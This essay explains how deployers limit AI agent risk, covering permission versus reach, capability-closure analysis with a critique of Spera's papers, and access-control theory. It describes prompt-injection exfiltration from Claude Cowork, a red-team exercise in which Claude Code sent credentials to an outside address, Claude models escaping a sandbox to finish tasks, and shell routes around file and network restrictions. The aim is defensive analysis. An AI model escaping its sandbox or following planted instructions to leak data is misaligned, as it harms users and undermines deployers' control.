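# When restricting an AI agent's capabilities limits harm, and when it does not

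## What a deployer can configure and what it means to bound risk

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. It requests an action, reads the result and uses it to choose the next action. Companies and private users now run agents on their own files, mail and accounts, and they try to prevent damage mostly by restricting what the agents can do. Whoever sets the agent up (the deployer) chooses which tools it has, which folders and websites those tools can access, what it carries over from one day to the next and when it must stop and ask. Some of these restrictions hold whatever the model does, but others do not, often because the agent can combine its remaining capabilities to do what the deployer meant to prevent. Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing these cases comes from computer security, which has dealt with the problem for decades.

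### How an agent works

An office assistant might be able to read its user's private files, read web pages, send messages and keep notes. Some deployers also give it a shell, a tool that runs any command on the computer. The user might ask it to look up a delivery date on a supplier's website, compare the date with the contract and let a colleague know.

The model only takes in text and produces text, so it can do none of this on its own. A surrounding program, the host, does the rest. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The host builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools with their descriptions, and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the host executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The office assistant's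 model first requests the supplier's page, and the host fetches it and adds its text to the prompt. The same steps repeat for the contract and then for the message to the colleague, and the loop stops when the model replies to the user without requesting another call. A single user request can involve hundreds of calls.

The model's context is the text it reads at a given moment, including instructions, tool descriptions, tool results and anything the host has retrieved from memory. Context accumulates. In Codex, each new request includes the earlier conversation until the host compresses it to save space. The supplier's page is therefore still in the context when the model reads the contract and when it writes the message.

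Many tools come from outside the host through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting a host to servers that offer tools and data. A server may be a program on the same machine or a remote service. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it released the current version in July. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that each server receives only the part of the conversation it needs and cannot see into other servers. The host keeps the full conversation, combines what the servers return and enforces the security policy.

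Skills and memory also add to the context. A skill is an installable bundle of instructions, often with code, that teaches the agent a procedure, such as how to file an expense claim. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's machine and takes requests through chat apps, each skill has a description of when to use it, instructions, and supporting files such as scripts (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026, *Security of OpenClaw Agents*). Memory is whatever the host stores and later puts back into the context, including recent conversations, the user's preferences, and the office assistant's own notes.

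### What a deployer can set

The deployer's choices together make up the configuration. Products word them differently, but most offer some version of these:

- Which tools the agent has at all. The office assistant's deployer can leave out the shell, or connect one MCP server and not another. A server can change its list of tools in the middle of a session, as Bolin notes, so connecting a server is not quite the same as choosing a set of tools.
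- Which files and networks the tools can touch. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three folder modes in Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for general office work: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. Cowork also keeps a list of approved network destinations.
- Which credentials (passwords, access keys, login tokens) the agent holds. Cowork leaves the user's own credentials in the operating system's keychain and gives the agent's virtual machine a limited token for the session.
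- When the agent must ask. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule can allow an action, deny it or prompt the user, and a deny rule overrides the other kinds.
- Whether notes and past conversations carry over into later sessions.
- Which skills the deployer installs, and from whom.

A setting is only as reliable as whatever enforces it. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation explains that the program, not the model, enforces permission rules; written instructions affect what the model tries to do but not what the program allows. An office assistant instructed never to message anyone outside the company might therefore still try, but a host that rejects outside addresses would block the message. The labels that MCP servers attach to their own tools do not enforce anything either. A server can mark a tool as read-only, and a host may then skip a confirmation, but the protocol's maintainers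 call these labels hints. Model Context Protocol (2026) points out that an untrusted server can claim a tool is read-only and delete the user's files anyway.

Enforced rules also have gaps. The Codex sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from MCP servers run outside it, with whatever guardrails their developers built. The University of Vermont similarly warns its Claude Code users that the agent can reach the same files through its built-in file tools or the shell, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. The office assistant's optional shell creates the same problem. If the deployer bars the file-reading tool from the payroll folder, a shell command will still print the same file unless something else blocks it.

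### Where the harm comes from

Prompt injection, the threat that gets most of the attention, happens when someone plants text in content the agent will read, such as a web page, an email, a shared document or a tool's output, and the model follows it as an instruction. The supplier's website might contain a hidden passage telling any AI that reads it to do something unrelated to delivery dates. Models cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's when both are in the same context. The office assistant is badly exposed because it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send messages out. Training and filters help a good deal. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 (by now an older model) succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. After 100 attempts, with the attacker adapting each time,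 the figure was 5–6%.

Even without an attacker, a model may cause harm by misreading a request and overwriting the wrong contract, or by taking an action nobody asked for because it helps finish the task. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. It expects more capable models to make fewer plain errors but to be better at finding routes around restrictions, including routes nobody thought to forbid. Users also cause harm, sometimes without knowing it. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's model-level defences check for departures from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instructions.

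A defence built for one of these causes can miss the others. For example, a filter for planted text does not help when the agent misreads a request. Keeping the credentials out of the agent's environment works against all of the causes, because the agent then has no credentials to leak.

### Permission and reach

A permission is an action that the configuration grants directly. Reach is everything the agent can bring about, directly or through other components. Security theorists call reach authority, and the distinction is central to *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro. In their example, Bob has no permission to read a password file, but Alice may read it and may talk to Bob. If she sends him copies of the text, he can read it without either of them breaking a rule. Bob's reach depends on how the permissions are arranged and on how Alice behaves, so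 it cannot be determined from a list of his own permissions. Later work in the same tradition, such as *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (2019), also separates current from eventual permission and authority, which matters once an agent can change its own settings.

Claude Cowork had this problem in production. Its list of approved network destinations had to include Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. A third party then showed Anthropic that a planted file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's access key could get Claude to upload other files from the user's folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. By permitting contact with that one address, the configuration also let Claude send files to any customer's account there.

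Anthropic fixed the problem with a filter that passes only requests carrying the session's own token. The company also now considers that approving a domain grants access to every function that anyone can call through it.

### Bounds and risk reduction

Anthropic splits the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Risk reduction means making harm less likely without ruling it out. A bound is a limit on harm that holds whatever the model decides to do. A deployer can test a supposed bound by assuming that the model issues the worst sequence of tool calls the host will execute, then asking what still cannot happen. Miller and Shapiro describe the same cautious analysis for ordinary programs. It looks only at the arrangement of permissions and treats every program as hostile. When asked whether something can happen, it returns either a "maybe" or a reliable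 "no", and only the "no" establishes a bound.

A deployer can easily mistake making a leak less likely for making it impossible. Suppose the deployer of the office assistant removes the shell and the messaging tool to keep the contract from leaking. The assistant can still read web pages, and each page request sends somebody else's server an address that the model wrote. A leak is now harder and perhaps much less likely, but the deployer has no bound on it until the host also restricts which addresses the model may request or the deployer removes the web tool. Even then, the bound covers only leaks by the agent. The assistant could still fill its notes with errors or misreport the contract to its user.

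Approval prompts are best counted as reducing risk rather than bounding it. The host holds the action back until a person agrees, so the limit depends on that person's attention, not on the model's good behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests may deserve approval, but Anthropic also reports that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. Approval also controls only whether an action runs. The sandbox and other isolation control what the action can touch once it runs, as Anthropic explains in its guide to permission modes. OpenClaw likewise says that its command approvals reduce the risk of accidental execution but do not make the file system read-only.

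Bounds limit harm only under certain conditions, mainly that the software enforcing them works. In Anthropic's experience, the widely used isolation software worked, and the failure in the Cowork case was in a network filter the company had written itself. Bounds can also make an agent less useful. In the company's web chat, Claude runs code in a temporary container with no access to the user's machine, which keeps the possible damage small but rules out a good deal of useful work. Sometimes, though, a bound lets an agent work with fewer interruptions. When Claude Code gained a sandbox that confines writing to the workspace and blocks the network by default, permission prompts fell by 84% because the agent could run freely inside it.

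### How users see configuration

People who run agents at home seem to judge risk largely by what they have connected. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, collected Reddit posts and comments about OpenClaw from the end of January to late April 2026. They kept the first-person accounts and used GPT-5 mini to code each for the value at stake, the part of the agent involved, whether the poster described the value as supported or undermined, and any outcome the poster attributed to the agent. That left 73,093 posts in six groups of values. One group, Bounded Reach, concerns what the agent may access and who controls that access.

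Within Bounded Reach, 2,425 posts carried an outcome. The most frequent was risk exposure, with 719 posts (29.6%), followed by task performance, with 585. In the risk-exposure posts, users mostly described access they had granted rather than damage, and they treated that access as fixed when they installed the agent. One user was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools". Another had put OpenClaw on a rented server so that it could not get at personal files. A third distinguished permission from reach, asking "whether it can touch anything outside the workspace indirectly". The value at stake was intact in only 11.4% of the risk-exposure posts, compared with 76.4% of the task-performance posts.

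The study's counts are more reliable than its interpretation. Ma and colleagues define risk exposure as harm that a post either reported or clearly anticipated, so the 719 posts include both. The finding that users meant access, not damage, comes from a close reading of 20 excerpts sampled from those posts. The study also counts posts, not people, and early adopters who write on Reddit are not typical users. Ma and colleagues give no rate of actual incidents and say that nothing in the study shows a narrower default would have prevented one.

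Treating reach as fixed at installation is reasonable for a program that runs locally and never changes. It fits a remote MCP server less well, because the operator can change what the tools do after the deployer has approved them. Users also change reach. In the posts about autonomy, Ma and colleagues found people steadily giving OpenClaw more to work with, including one who was arranging for it to have a phone number and access to a debit card.

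## How separately safe capabilities combine into an unsafe set

Giving an agent one more tool can add more capabilities than the tool provides on its own, because it may be the missing part of something the agent could almost do already. A deployer can therefore check every tool separately, find each one safe, and still end up with an unsafe set.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a small mathematical framework for working out when separately safe capabilities combine into an unsafe set. Its central theorem is correct and takes a few lines to prove. Several of its other claims are wrong, including some that would matter to anyone using the framework to audit a real agent.

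### Capabilities, rules and closure

Spera treats a system as a set of points, each standing for one capability. A capability can be a tool, a kind of access, or something the system can achieve, such as booking a flight. Combination rules link the points. A rule fires only when the system has all of the rule's input capabilities. It then adds its output capabilities without using up the inputs, so the system never loses a capability it has gained.

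The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is the set of all capabilities obtainable from A by repeatedly applying the combination rules. Each round of the calculation applies every rule whose inputs are all in the current set, then adds the outputs to the set. The calculation ends when a round adds nothing new, which must happen eventually because there are only finitely many capabilities. In Spera's travel-booking example, an agent starts with two capabilities, understanding the request and looking up the user's profile. After five rounds it has all twelve, the last being a discounted bundle that requires a flight, a hotel and insurance. A program that keeps count of each rule's missing inputs can compute the closure in time proportional to n + mk, for n capabilities and m rules with at most k inputs each.

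The deployer also names a set F of forbidden outcomes. A starting set is safe if its closure contains nothing from F, and the safe region is the collection of all safe starting sets. The starting set lists the agent's permissions, and the closure is an estimate of its reach.

### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

According to the theorem, combining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one. Spera proves it with three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together yield f. An agent with only u₁ cannot fire the rule, so cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe. Likewise, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}. An agent with both fires the rule in the first round, so cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

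Two separately safe sets of capabilities, A and B, can't combine into an unsafe one if every rule has exactly one input. Any capability c in cl(A ∪ B), the closure of the two sets combined, is either a starting capability or traces back to one through a chain of single-input rules. If that starting capability is in A, then A alone is enough to produce c, and the same holds for B. So every capability in cl(A ∪ B) is already in cl(A) or cl(B), and if neither of those contains a forbidden outcome, cl(A ∪ B) doesn't either. Joint rules break this argument because c can then depend on one capability from A and another from B. Spera's justification is weaker because it relies on cl(A ∪ B) containing both cl(A) and cl(B), which is also true with joint rules.

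Spera describes two agents pooling their capabilities, but the same reasoning applies to one agent whose user adds a tool. Spera presents the theorem as the first formal proof of its kind for capabilities, although security researchers had proved related results about combined systems decades earlier, including that no algorithm can settle some versions of the question.

Spera's follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), presents an unsafe agent as safe, which shows why it is better to compute closures than to compare lists by eye. In its telecom example, a billing agent has capability 3, a payment agent has capability 10, and the two capabilities combine into a forbidden one. The paper presents the agents as safe separately but unsafe together. But the payment agent also has capability 1, which yields capability 3 under another of the paper's rules for the same deployment, so the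 payment agent can reach the forbidden capability on its own.

### The office assistant

Suppose the office assistant can have any of three capabilities: reading private files, reading untrusted content, and sending messages outside the company. The untrusted content is incoming email that the host delivers. A web tool that could request any address would also count as a way of sending. The forbidden outcome is a leak in which planted text gets the assistant to send private data to an attacker. The instruction comes from the email, the data comes from the files, and the outgoing message takes the data to the attacker, so the rule for a leak has all three capabilities as inputs. If the assistant has only two of them, the rule cannot fire, and the closure is just those two capabilities. Meta's Rule of Two for agents gives design advice based on the same observation.

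Some experimental evidence supports treating untrusted content, private data and outside channels as a joint danger. *Unsafe Only in Combination*, a 2026 conference paper, introduces a test that uses matched variants of existing security benchmarks to estimate how far the risk from all three together exceeds the sum of their separate risks. The paper also describes a defence that assigns weights to dangerous combinations and changes unsafe tool calls as little as possible. The defence cut the rate of successful attacks from 27.03% to 1.18%. That greatly reduces the risk but does not put a bound on it, since about one attack in 85 still worked.

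A shell can read files and contact other computers, so adding one introduces two rules, each with the shell as its only input. One yields private reading and the other yields sending.

| Starting set | What the rules add | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private reading, untrusted reading | Nothing | Safe |
| Private reading, sending | Nothing | Safe |
| Untrusted reading, sending | Nothing | Safe |
| Private reading, untrusted reading, sending | The leak | Unsafe |
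| Shell | Private reading and sending | Safe |
| Shell, untrusted reading | Private reading and sending, then the leak | Unsafe |

In the last row, the deployer has switched off both the file tool and the message tool. This does not prevent the leak, because the shell restores both capabilities in the first round and the leak follows in the second.

A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if the deployer removes any one member. Apart from the leak itself, this example has two: the original three capabilities, and the shell with untrusted reading. Every unsafe configuration contains at least one of them. Of the sixteen ways to switch the four components on or off, five are unsafe. Four of those include both the shell and untrusted reading, and the fifth is the original three capabilities without the shell.

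Claude Code's file restrictions apply only partly to its shell. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule denying access to a file also covers shell commands that Claude Code recognises as file commands, but not a search through a whole folder that never names the file, or a script that opens the file itself. Restricting the web-fetch tool likewise does not block network access while the shell is available, because ordinary command-line programs can contact any address. Anthropic recommends the sandbox for limits that must hold however the model writes a command. A deployer can also deny the shell by name, which removes the tool. Denying particular commands is weaker, because the shell remains available and can often run the same program through a differently written command.

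The table also leaves out the rule that the shell yields untrusted reading. A shell that can contact any address can download untrusted pages as well as send data. Once the deployer adds this rule, the shell is unsafe on its own and the fifth row is wrong, although the assistant's abilities have not changed.

### Removing a component

In Spera's framework, removing a capability never makes a safe set unsafe. If A is a subset of B, every rule that fires from A also fires from B, so cl(A) is a subset of cl(B). If cl(B) contains nothing forbidden, then neither does cl(A). A deployer who has shown that a configuration is safe can therefore remove capabilities from it without checking again.

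This fails in practice when the component is a safeguard. Suppose the office assistant's host filters outgoing messages to stop any that contain text from a contract. If the deployer turns the filter off because it is slow, the assistant has one fewer component and can leak more. Spera's rules cannot represent this, because a rule fires when capabilities are present and no rule can require that something be absent. In the follow-up, Spera shows that this restriction is built into the framework, and lists revocable capabilities among the cases the framework does not directly cover.

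Claude Code users can install mods, which are add-ons that can answer permission checks. If a company has imposed managed settings on the machine, a mod cannot by default approve a tool call that a deny rule refuses. If the machine has no managed settings and the session has no company login, a mod can approve that call. So when there is no company login, removing one component, the managed settings, increases what the agent can do.

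A deployer can work around this by treating safeguards as part of the rules rather than as capabilities. With the filter on, the list has no rule for leaking a contract by message. Turning the filter off adds that rule, so the deployer must recompute the closure. Spera gives a correct shortcut. If the old closure is missing at least one of the new rule's inputs, it stays the same. Otherwise, the deployer adds the rule's outputs to the starting set and computes the closure again.

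### Rules that nobody has listed

A closure calculation can give a reliable "no", in Miller and Shapiro's sense, only if its rules cover everything the model and its tools could do in combination. If the deployer overlooks that a page request can send data out, the calculation will classify an assistant with access to private files and an unrestricted web tool as safe.

The rules also depend on the model. A model that can write a working script can do more with a shell than one that cannot. Replacing the model can therefore add rules even if the deployer changes nothing else, so a configuration found safe with last year's model may not be safe with this year's.

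Spera considers missing rules by counting how many new ones an adversary would need to make a safe configuration unsafe. By Spera's criterion, this number is one whenever some possible rule leads from capabilities in the closure to a forbidden outcome. Such a rule always exists unless something outside the framework limits which rules are possible. Without such a limit, the number is one for every safe configuration, so it cannot distinguish robust configurations from fragile ones.

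Spera also suggests learning the rules from logs of past sessions. The formula for the number of sessions needed is (n²ᵏ + ln(1/δ))/ε, where n is the number of capabilities, k is the maximum number of inputs per rule, ε is the error allowed and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For 12 capabilities and at most two inputs per rule, with ε and δ both at 5%, Spera reports that about 6,600 sessions are enough. But the formula gives about 415,000, since n²ᵏ is 12⁴, or 20,736. Logs also can't reveal a rule that no recorded session used, such as a route that only a newer model would find.

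### Diminishing returns and minimal sets

Spera claims that closure gain is submodular, which means that it has diminishing returns. A new capability should add at least as much to a small set as to any larger set that contains the small one. The example used to prove the main theorem refutes this. Starting from nothing, adding u₁ or u₂ alone gains 1, but adding both gains 3, because f comes with them. So u₂ adds 1 when the agent has nothing and 2 when it already has u₁. Spera's proof assumes that the size of a closure always has diminishing returns, which is false for the joint rules that the framework is meant to describe.

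The error matters because Spera uses diminishing returns to guarantee that a greedy method works well. The method repeatedly adds whichever capability gains the most at that step, and is supposed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible total. Suppose capabilities a and b unlock a hundred others, but only together, while c and d each unlock one other capability alone. If it can add two capabilities, the greedy method takes c and d and gains 4 in total, whereas taking a and b would have gained 102. Spera's guarantee for a greedy defence, which removes dangerous rules one at a time, depends on the same result, so it is unsupported too.

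Spera also wrongly claims that deciding whether a given set B is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete, which would place it among problems with no known fast algorithm. One fast algorithm computes cl(B) and confirms that it contains a forbidden outcome. Then, for each member of B, it computes the closure of B without that member and confirms that it contains none. Removing members one at a time is enough, because removing more can only shrink the closure. A set of ten tools therefore takes eleven closure calculations. Because this algorithm is fast, the problem can be coNP-complete only if P equals NP, which no one has proved.

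The mistake seems to come from the theory of transversals. A transversal of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them. Spera cites earlier work by Eiter and Gottlob to claim that recognising a minimal transversal is coNP-complete, but the same one-at-a-time test works there. The difficult problem in Eiter and Gottlob's *Hypergraph Transversal Computation and Related Problems in Logic and AI* (2002) is deciding whether a given list contains all the minimal transversals. They think even that problem is "most likely not" coNP-complete, because a known algorithm solves it in only slightly more than polynomial time. Spera repeats the coNP claim in the follow-up. Spera also cites Eiter and Gottlob's earlier work for a method of listing every minimal set in time polynomial in the length of the list, but in 2002 Eiter and Gottlob still called it an open question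 whether such a method exists for transversals.

Listing every minimal unsafe set can take a long time because there can be so many. Suppose a forbidden outcome needs 20 ingredients and two different tools can supply each one. Any choice of one tool per ingredient is a minimal unsafe set, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, of them. Spera proposes computing the full list in advance and checking each new group of agents against it. With a list that long, it would be quicker to pool the group's capabilities and compute one closure.

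### Reviewing additions one at a time

Spera's main proposal for auditors is a map of what an agent could safely acquire next. The map includes the near-miss frontier, which contains every capability that is safe to add and is the only missing input of some rule. Spera argues that the map is complete because the agent can reach any safe goal two or more acquisitions away by starting from this frontier.

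The argument fails when the agent lacks two of the inputs a rule needs. Suppose a harmless goal g needs both x and y, and the agent has neither. Adding just one of them doesn't make g reachable, so the frontier is empty, yet the agent can reach g by acquiring x and then y. The map also ranks single additions by how much they unlock, but a ranking of limited length can leave out x and y because neither unlocks anything alone.

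Warnings can miss unsafe combinations in the same way. Suppose the office assistant can only read private files. One employee asks to connect incoming email, another asks for a messaging tool, and an administrator checks each request against the current configuration. Both pass, because the leak rule requires all three capabilities and each request would give the assistant only two. Once both are installed, the assistant is unsafe. The administrator can prevent this by checking the second request against a configuration that already includes the first, which takes one more closure calculation.

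### How common joint dependencies are

Spera also tried to measure how often agents' tasks involve joint dependencies, using 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. ToolBench, where agents call a wide range of online services, supplied 500 runs. TaskBench, which breaks tasks into steps and records how the tools depend on each other, supplied the other 400. Spera extracted the dependencies from each run and labelled the run as joint if at least one dependency had several required inputs. TaskBench already included human-verified annotations of these dependencies. Spera labelled 383 runs as joint, or 42.6% (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 36.5% in TaskBench and about 47% in ToolBench.

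The figure suggests that an audit of single inputs alone would misdescribe a good share of ordinary multi-tool work. It does not measure how often combinations are dangerous. Most joint dependencies are probably harmless, like needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight, and benchmark tasks are weak evidence of which skills people install together. Spera also reports that a planner using the framework never made the error of firing a rule on partial inputs, while a simple workflow planner had an error rate of 38.2% on the joint runs whose steps finished at different times. The framework's error rate is zero by definition, because Spera counted an error only when a planner fired a rule that the framework would have held back.

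There is also some doubt about where the data came from, because the original paper and the follow-up contradict each other. The original paper attributes the 42.6% to the two public benchmarks. In the follow-up, Spera gives the same figure, with the same confidence interval, as the share of sessions in a telecom deployment with 12 capabilities.

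## What access-control theory proves about limiting rights

Spera's closure calculation always ends because the list of capabilities is fixed and the system never loses one. Real permissions change more freely. Users share folders, administrators withdraw access, and some agents create other agents and give them tools. In the 1970s, computer scientists began to ask whether anyone could still predict where a permission would end up. Depending on the rules for changing permissions, a program can work this out almost immediately or no algorithm can work it out at all.

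### The access matrix and the safety question

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, describe permissions with an access matrix. This is a table with a row for each subject (an active party, such as a user or a running program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has to the object. Suppose the office assistant shares a notes file with a second agent that handles payroll:

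| | Contract | Payroll folder | Shared notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | own, read | own, read | own, read |
| Office assistant | read | none | read, write |
| Payroll agent | none | read | read, write |

A set of commands determines how the table can change. Each command checks that certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed series of steps. A step can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. In the paper's simplest example, any program can create a file, which it then owns, and a file's owner can give anyone any right to it except ownership.

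The safety question is whether some sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that lacks it. A right that a command enters and immediately deletes still counts, because a program could read the file in between. Harrison and colleagues advise removing trusted parties from the table before asking. Otherwise the answer is usually an unhelpful yes, since the user could give the assistant access to the payroll folder at any time.

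With the user removed, the assistant can never gain permission to read the payroll folder under the example's rules, because only an owner can give it that permission. Neither agent owns the folder, and no command makes anyone the owner of an existing file. This holds however many new files the agents create.

The result depends on the commands that change the access matrix as much as on the matrix itself. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) points out that an access matrix does not fully describe a security mechanism without rules for how access can change. Similarly, a settings page that lists only an agent's current permissions does not show how those permissions can change.

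### Why no algorithm works for every system

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every set of commands and every starting table. Their proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, a minimal abstract computer. The machine has a tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. A finite list of instructions determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which internal state the machine enters next. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

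The imitation works as follows:

- Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- A subject's right to itself stands for the symbol in its cell.
- The subject at the head's position has a further right to itself, which stands for the machine's current state.
- Each instruction becomes a command that checks for a particular state and symbol, replaces the symbol and passes the new state to the neighbouring subject.
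- When the head moves past the last cell used so far, the command also creates a new subject.

The right that stands for the final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided the safety question would therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible. Writing a separate algorithm for each product would not solve the problem. Harrison and colleagues note that a single fixed set of commands can imitate a universal machine, which can run any program, and no algorithm can answer the safety question for all of that system's starting tables.

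### What a deployer can still prove

The theorem shows that no single method can decide whether every configuration is safe. A particular configuration can still be safe, and people can still prove it, as the payroll example shows. Harrison and colleagues compare this to programming languages, where no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but designers can still prove that a particular language's grammar is unambiguous. Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread the 1976 paper as saying that safety is never decidable, and they cite three protection systems for which it is decidable.

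Much of the difficulty comes from commands that create things. Without them the table never grows, so an algorithm can always answer the question, but Harrison and colleagues showed that this version is PSPACE-complete, which probably means that the time needed grows exponentially. If the commands cannot delete anything either, the answer can be found by adding every right the commands allow until no more can be added. Forbidding deletion alone is not enough, because the question is undecidable even for systems that never remove a right, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

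The paper's other decidable case allows each command only one step. No command can then create a file and also give someone a right to it, so new files start with no rights attached and barely help anyone reach a leak, which limits how long a search has to run. Tripunitara and Li later found that the proof wrongly assumes deletions never matter. Deleting a right and entering it again counts as a leak under the paper's own definition. They supply a corrected proof, and the general undecidability result stands. The one-step case has little practical use, since it excludes even the rule that whoever creates a file owns it.

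### Passing a right along a chain

Researchers responded to the undecidability result by fixing the commands in advance and studying what those commands allow. Jones, Lipton and Snyder warned in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (1976) that simple protection rules can interact in complicated ways, which informal arguments often miss. The best-known result of this work is the take-grant model. Lipton and Snyder gave a fast test for it in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (1977).

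In the model, a labelled arrow from one party to another represents a permission. If the assistant has a "take" right over something, it can copy any right that thing has. If it has a "grant" right over something, it can give that thing any right the assistant has. Any subject can also create new subjects or objects, give itself any rights over them, and drop any of its own rights.

Suppose the office assistant has a grant right over the payroll agent, so that it can pass on files for processing. The payroll agent can read the payroll folder but has no rights over the assistant. This looks like a one-way arrangement, but the assistant can still end up with the right to read the folder. The chain below follows an example in Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*:

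1. The assistant creates a drop box, with take and grant rights over it.
2. The assistant gives the payroll agent the grant right over the drop box.
3. The payroll agent puts its right to read the payroll folder into the drop box.
4. The assistant takes that right out.

The drop box might be a shared folder, and the right an access link saved in it. The right passed from the payroll agent to the assistant, even though the original arrow pointed from the assistant to the payroll agent. In general, if take or grant arrows connect a group of subjects, any right that one of them has can reach all the others, whichever way the arrows point. Passive objects between subjects complicate the test for whether a right can spread, but the test still takes time proportional to the number of parties and arrows.

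A deployer whose product follows these rules can therefore get a definite answer, even though agents can create new things without limit. The answer does not carry over to products with other rules. If a host refuses to store access links in shared folders, the third step fails, and the model overestimates how far access can spread. If an administrator's script can also hand out permissions, access can spread further than the model predicts.

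The payroll agent has to cooperate in the third step. Snyder also analyses theft, in which someone gains a right although nobody who starts with it gives it away. Theft is impossible here because the assistant would need a take right over the payroll agent. Nobody starts with one, and the rules cannot produce a new kind of right over an existing party. Snyder also shows how to find the minimum number of subjects that must act for a right to spread, which is two in this example.

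These results are less reassuring for language models than for people. Planted text could persuade the payroll agent to give away its right, so a deployer should rely on the test that assumes everyone cooperates. Requiring two agents to cooperate is also weak protection if both run the same model and read the same document.

### Agents that create agents

Creating a subagent adds a row to the table, just as extending the tape does in the Turing machine proof. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) formally models systems in which agents create subagents. In the model, every agent has a role and a set of capabilities, which may include creating agents, ending them and exchanging messages. A new agent inherits all of its parent's memory, a selected part of it, or none.

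Cai and colleagues set three conditions for a correct implementation. By default, any agent other than the main agent may terminate only its direct children. A subagent may see no more of its parent's memory than its inheritance setting allows. It may use only the tools and data authorised for its role. A standard installation of OpenClaw violated all three conditions. The failures also appeared with models from five other vendors, so Cai and colleagues attribute them to the framework rather than the model.

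Even a system that meets these conditions can let permissions grow, because the conditions do not restrict which role a parent may give its child. An assistant without payroll access could create a subagent whose role includes that access, then ask the subagent for the payroll figures.

A stricter rule prevents this. If a child agent can never receive a permission that its parent lacks, and nothing else in the system adds permissions, then no agent in the family can have a permission that the main agent lacked at the start, however many agents there are. Proving this bound requires no general algorithm. But the bound covers only permissions, and two subagents with individually harmless permissions can still achieve something together that neither could alone.

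### Permission is not authority

The payroll table shows that an agent's permissions may be a poor guide to the information it can reach. The assistant never gains permission to read the payroll folder, but if the payroll agent copies salaries into the shared notes, the assistant can read them there. The answer to Harrison and colleagues' safety question about the folder is still "safe", because the right to read it has not passed to another agent.

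Miller and Shapiro adapted their distinction between permission and authority from Bishop and Snyder's work on the transfer of rights. Miller and Shapiro's cautious analysis gives a "maybe" for the assistant, because the permissions allow data to pass from the folder through the payroll agent to the notes.

Access-control theory can prove that a program will never gain a right if no path exists for the right to reach it. This is especially useful in object-capability systems, where a program can reach only the objects it has references to. One program can give a second access to a third only if the first already has access to both. Two groups of programs with no connection between them can therefore never become connected, and Miller and colleagues use this to rebut the claim that such systems cannot confine a program.

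Analysts can sometimes rule out access that otherwise seems possible by taking a program's behaviour into account. Suppose the payroll agent can reach the folder only through a small program that returns department totals. An analysis that treats every program as hostile must assume that individual salaries can get through, but someone who has read the program's code can rule that out. Miller and Shapiro argue that decades of security theory ignored such programs and wrongly declared some policies impossible to enforce. This suggests putting an agent's limits in ordinary code that people can check, because nobody can yet read a language model in the same way to find out what it will never do.

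Intermediate programs also make access revocable. In Miller and colleagues' example, Alice gives Bob access to a forwarder that passes his messages to Carol, and keeps a separate control that turns the forwarder off. Turning it off also cuts off anyone Bob has shared his access with. It does not recover anything Bob has already copied, so a deployer who revokes an agent's access to a folder still has to deal with whatever the agent copied into its notes.

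### The confused deputy

A program can also do harm with permissions it legitimately has, because someone else chooses what it uses them on. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had permission to write to its own directory to record usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the billing information with the debugging output.

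The user had no permission to change the billing file, and the compiler's code had been correct when its programmers wrote it. The problem arose because the compiler had permissions from both the user and the company but could not specify which it was using. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon had programs that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which here means references that both identify a file and authorise its use. The compiler would receive a reference to the statistics file from the company and one to the output file from the user. A user without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a reference to it.

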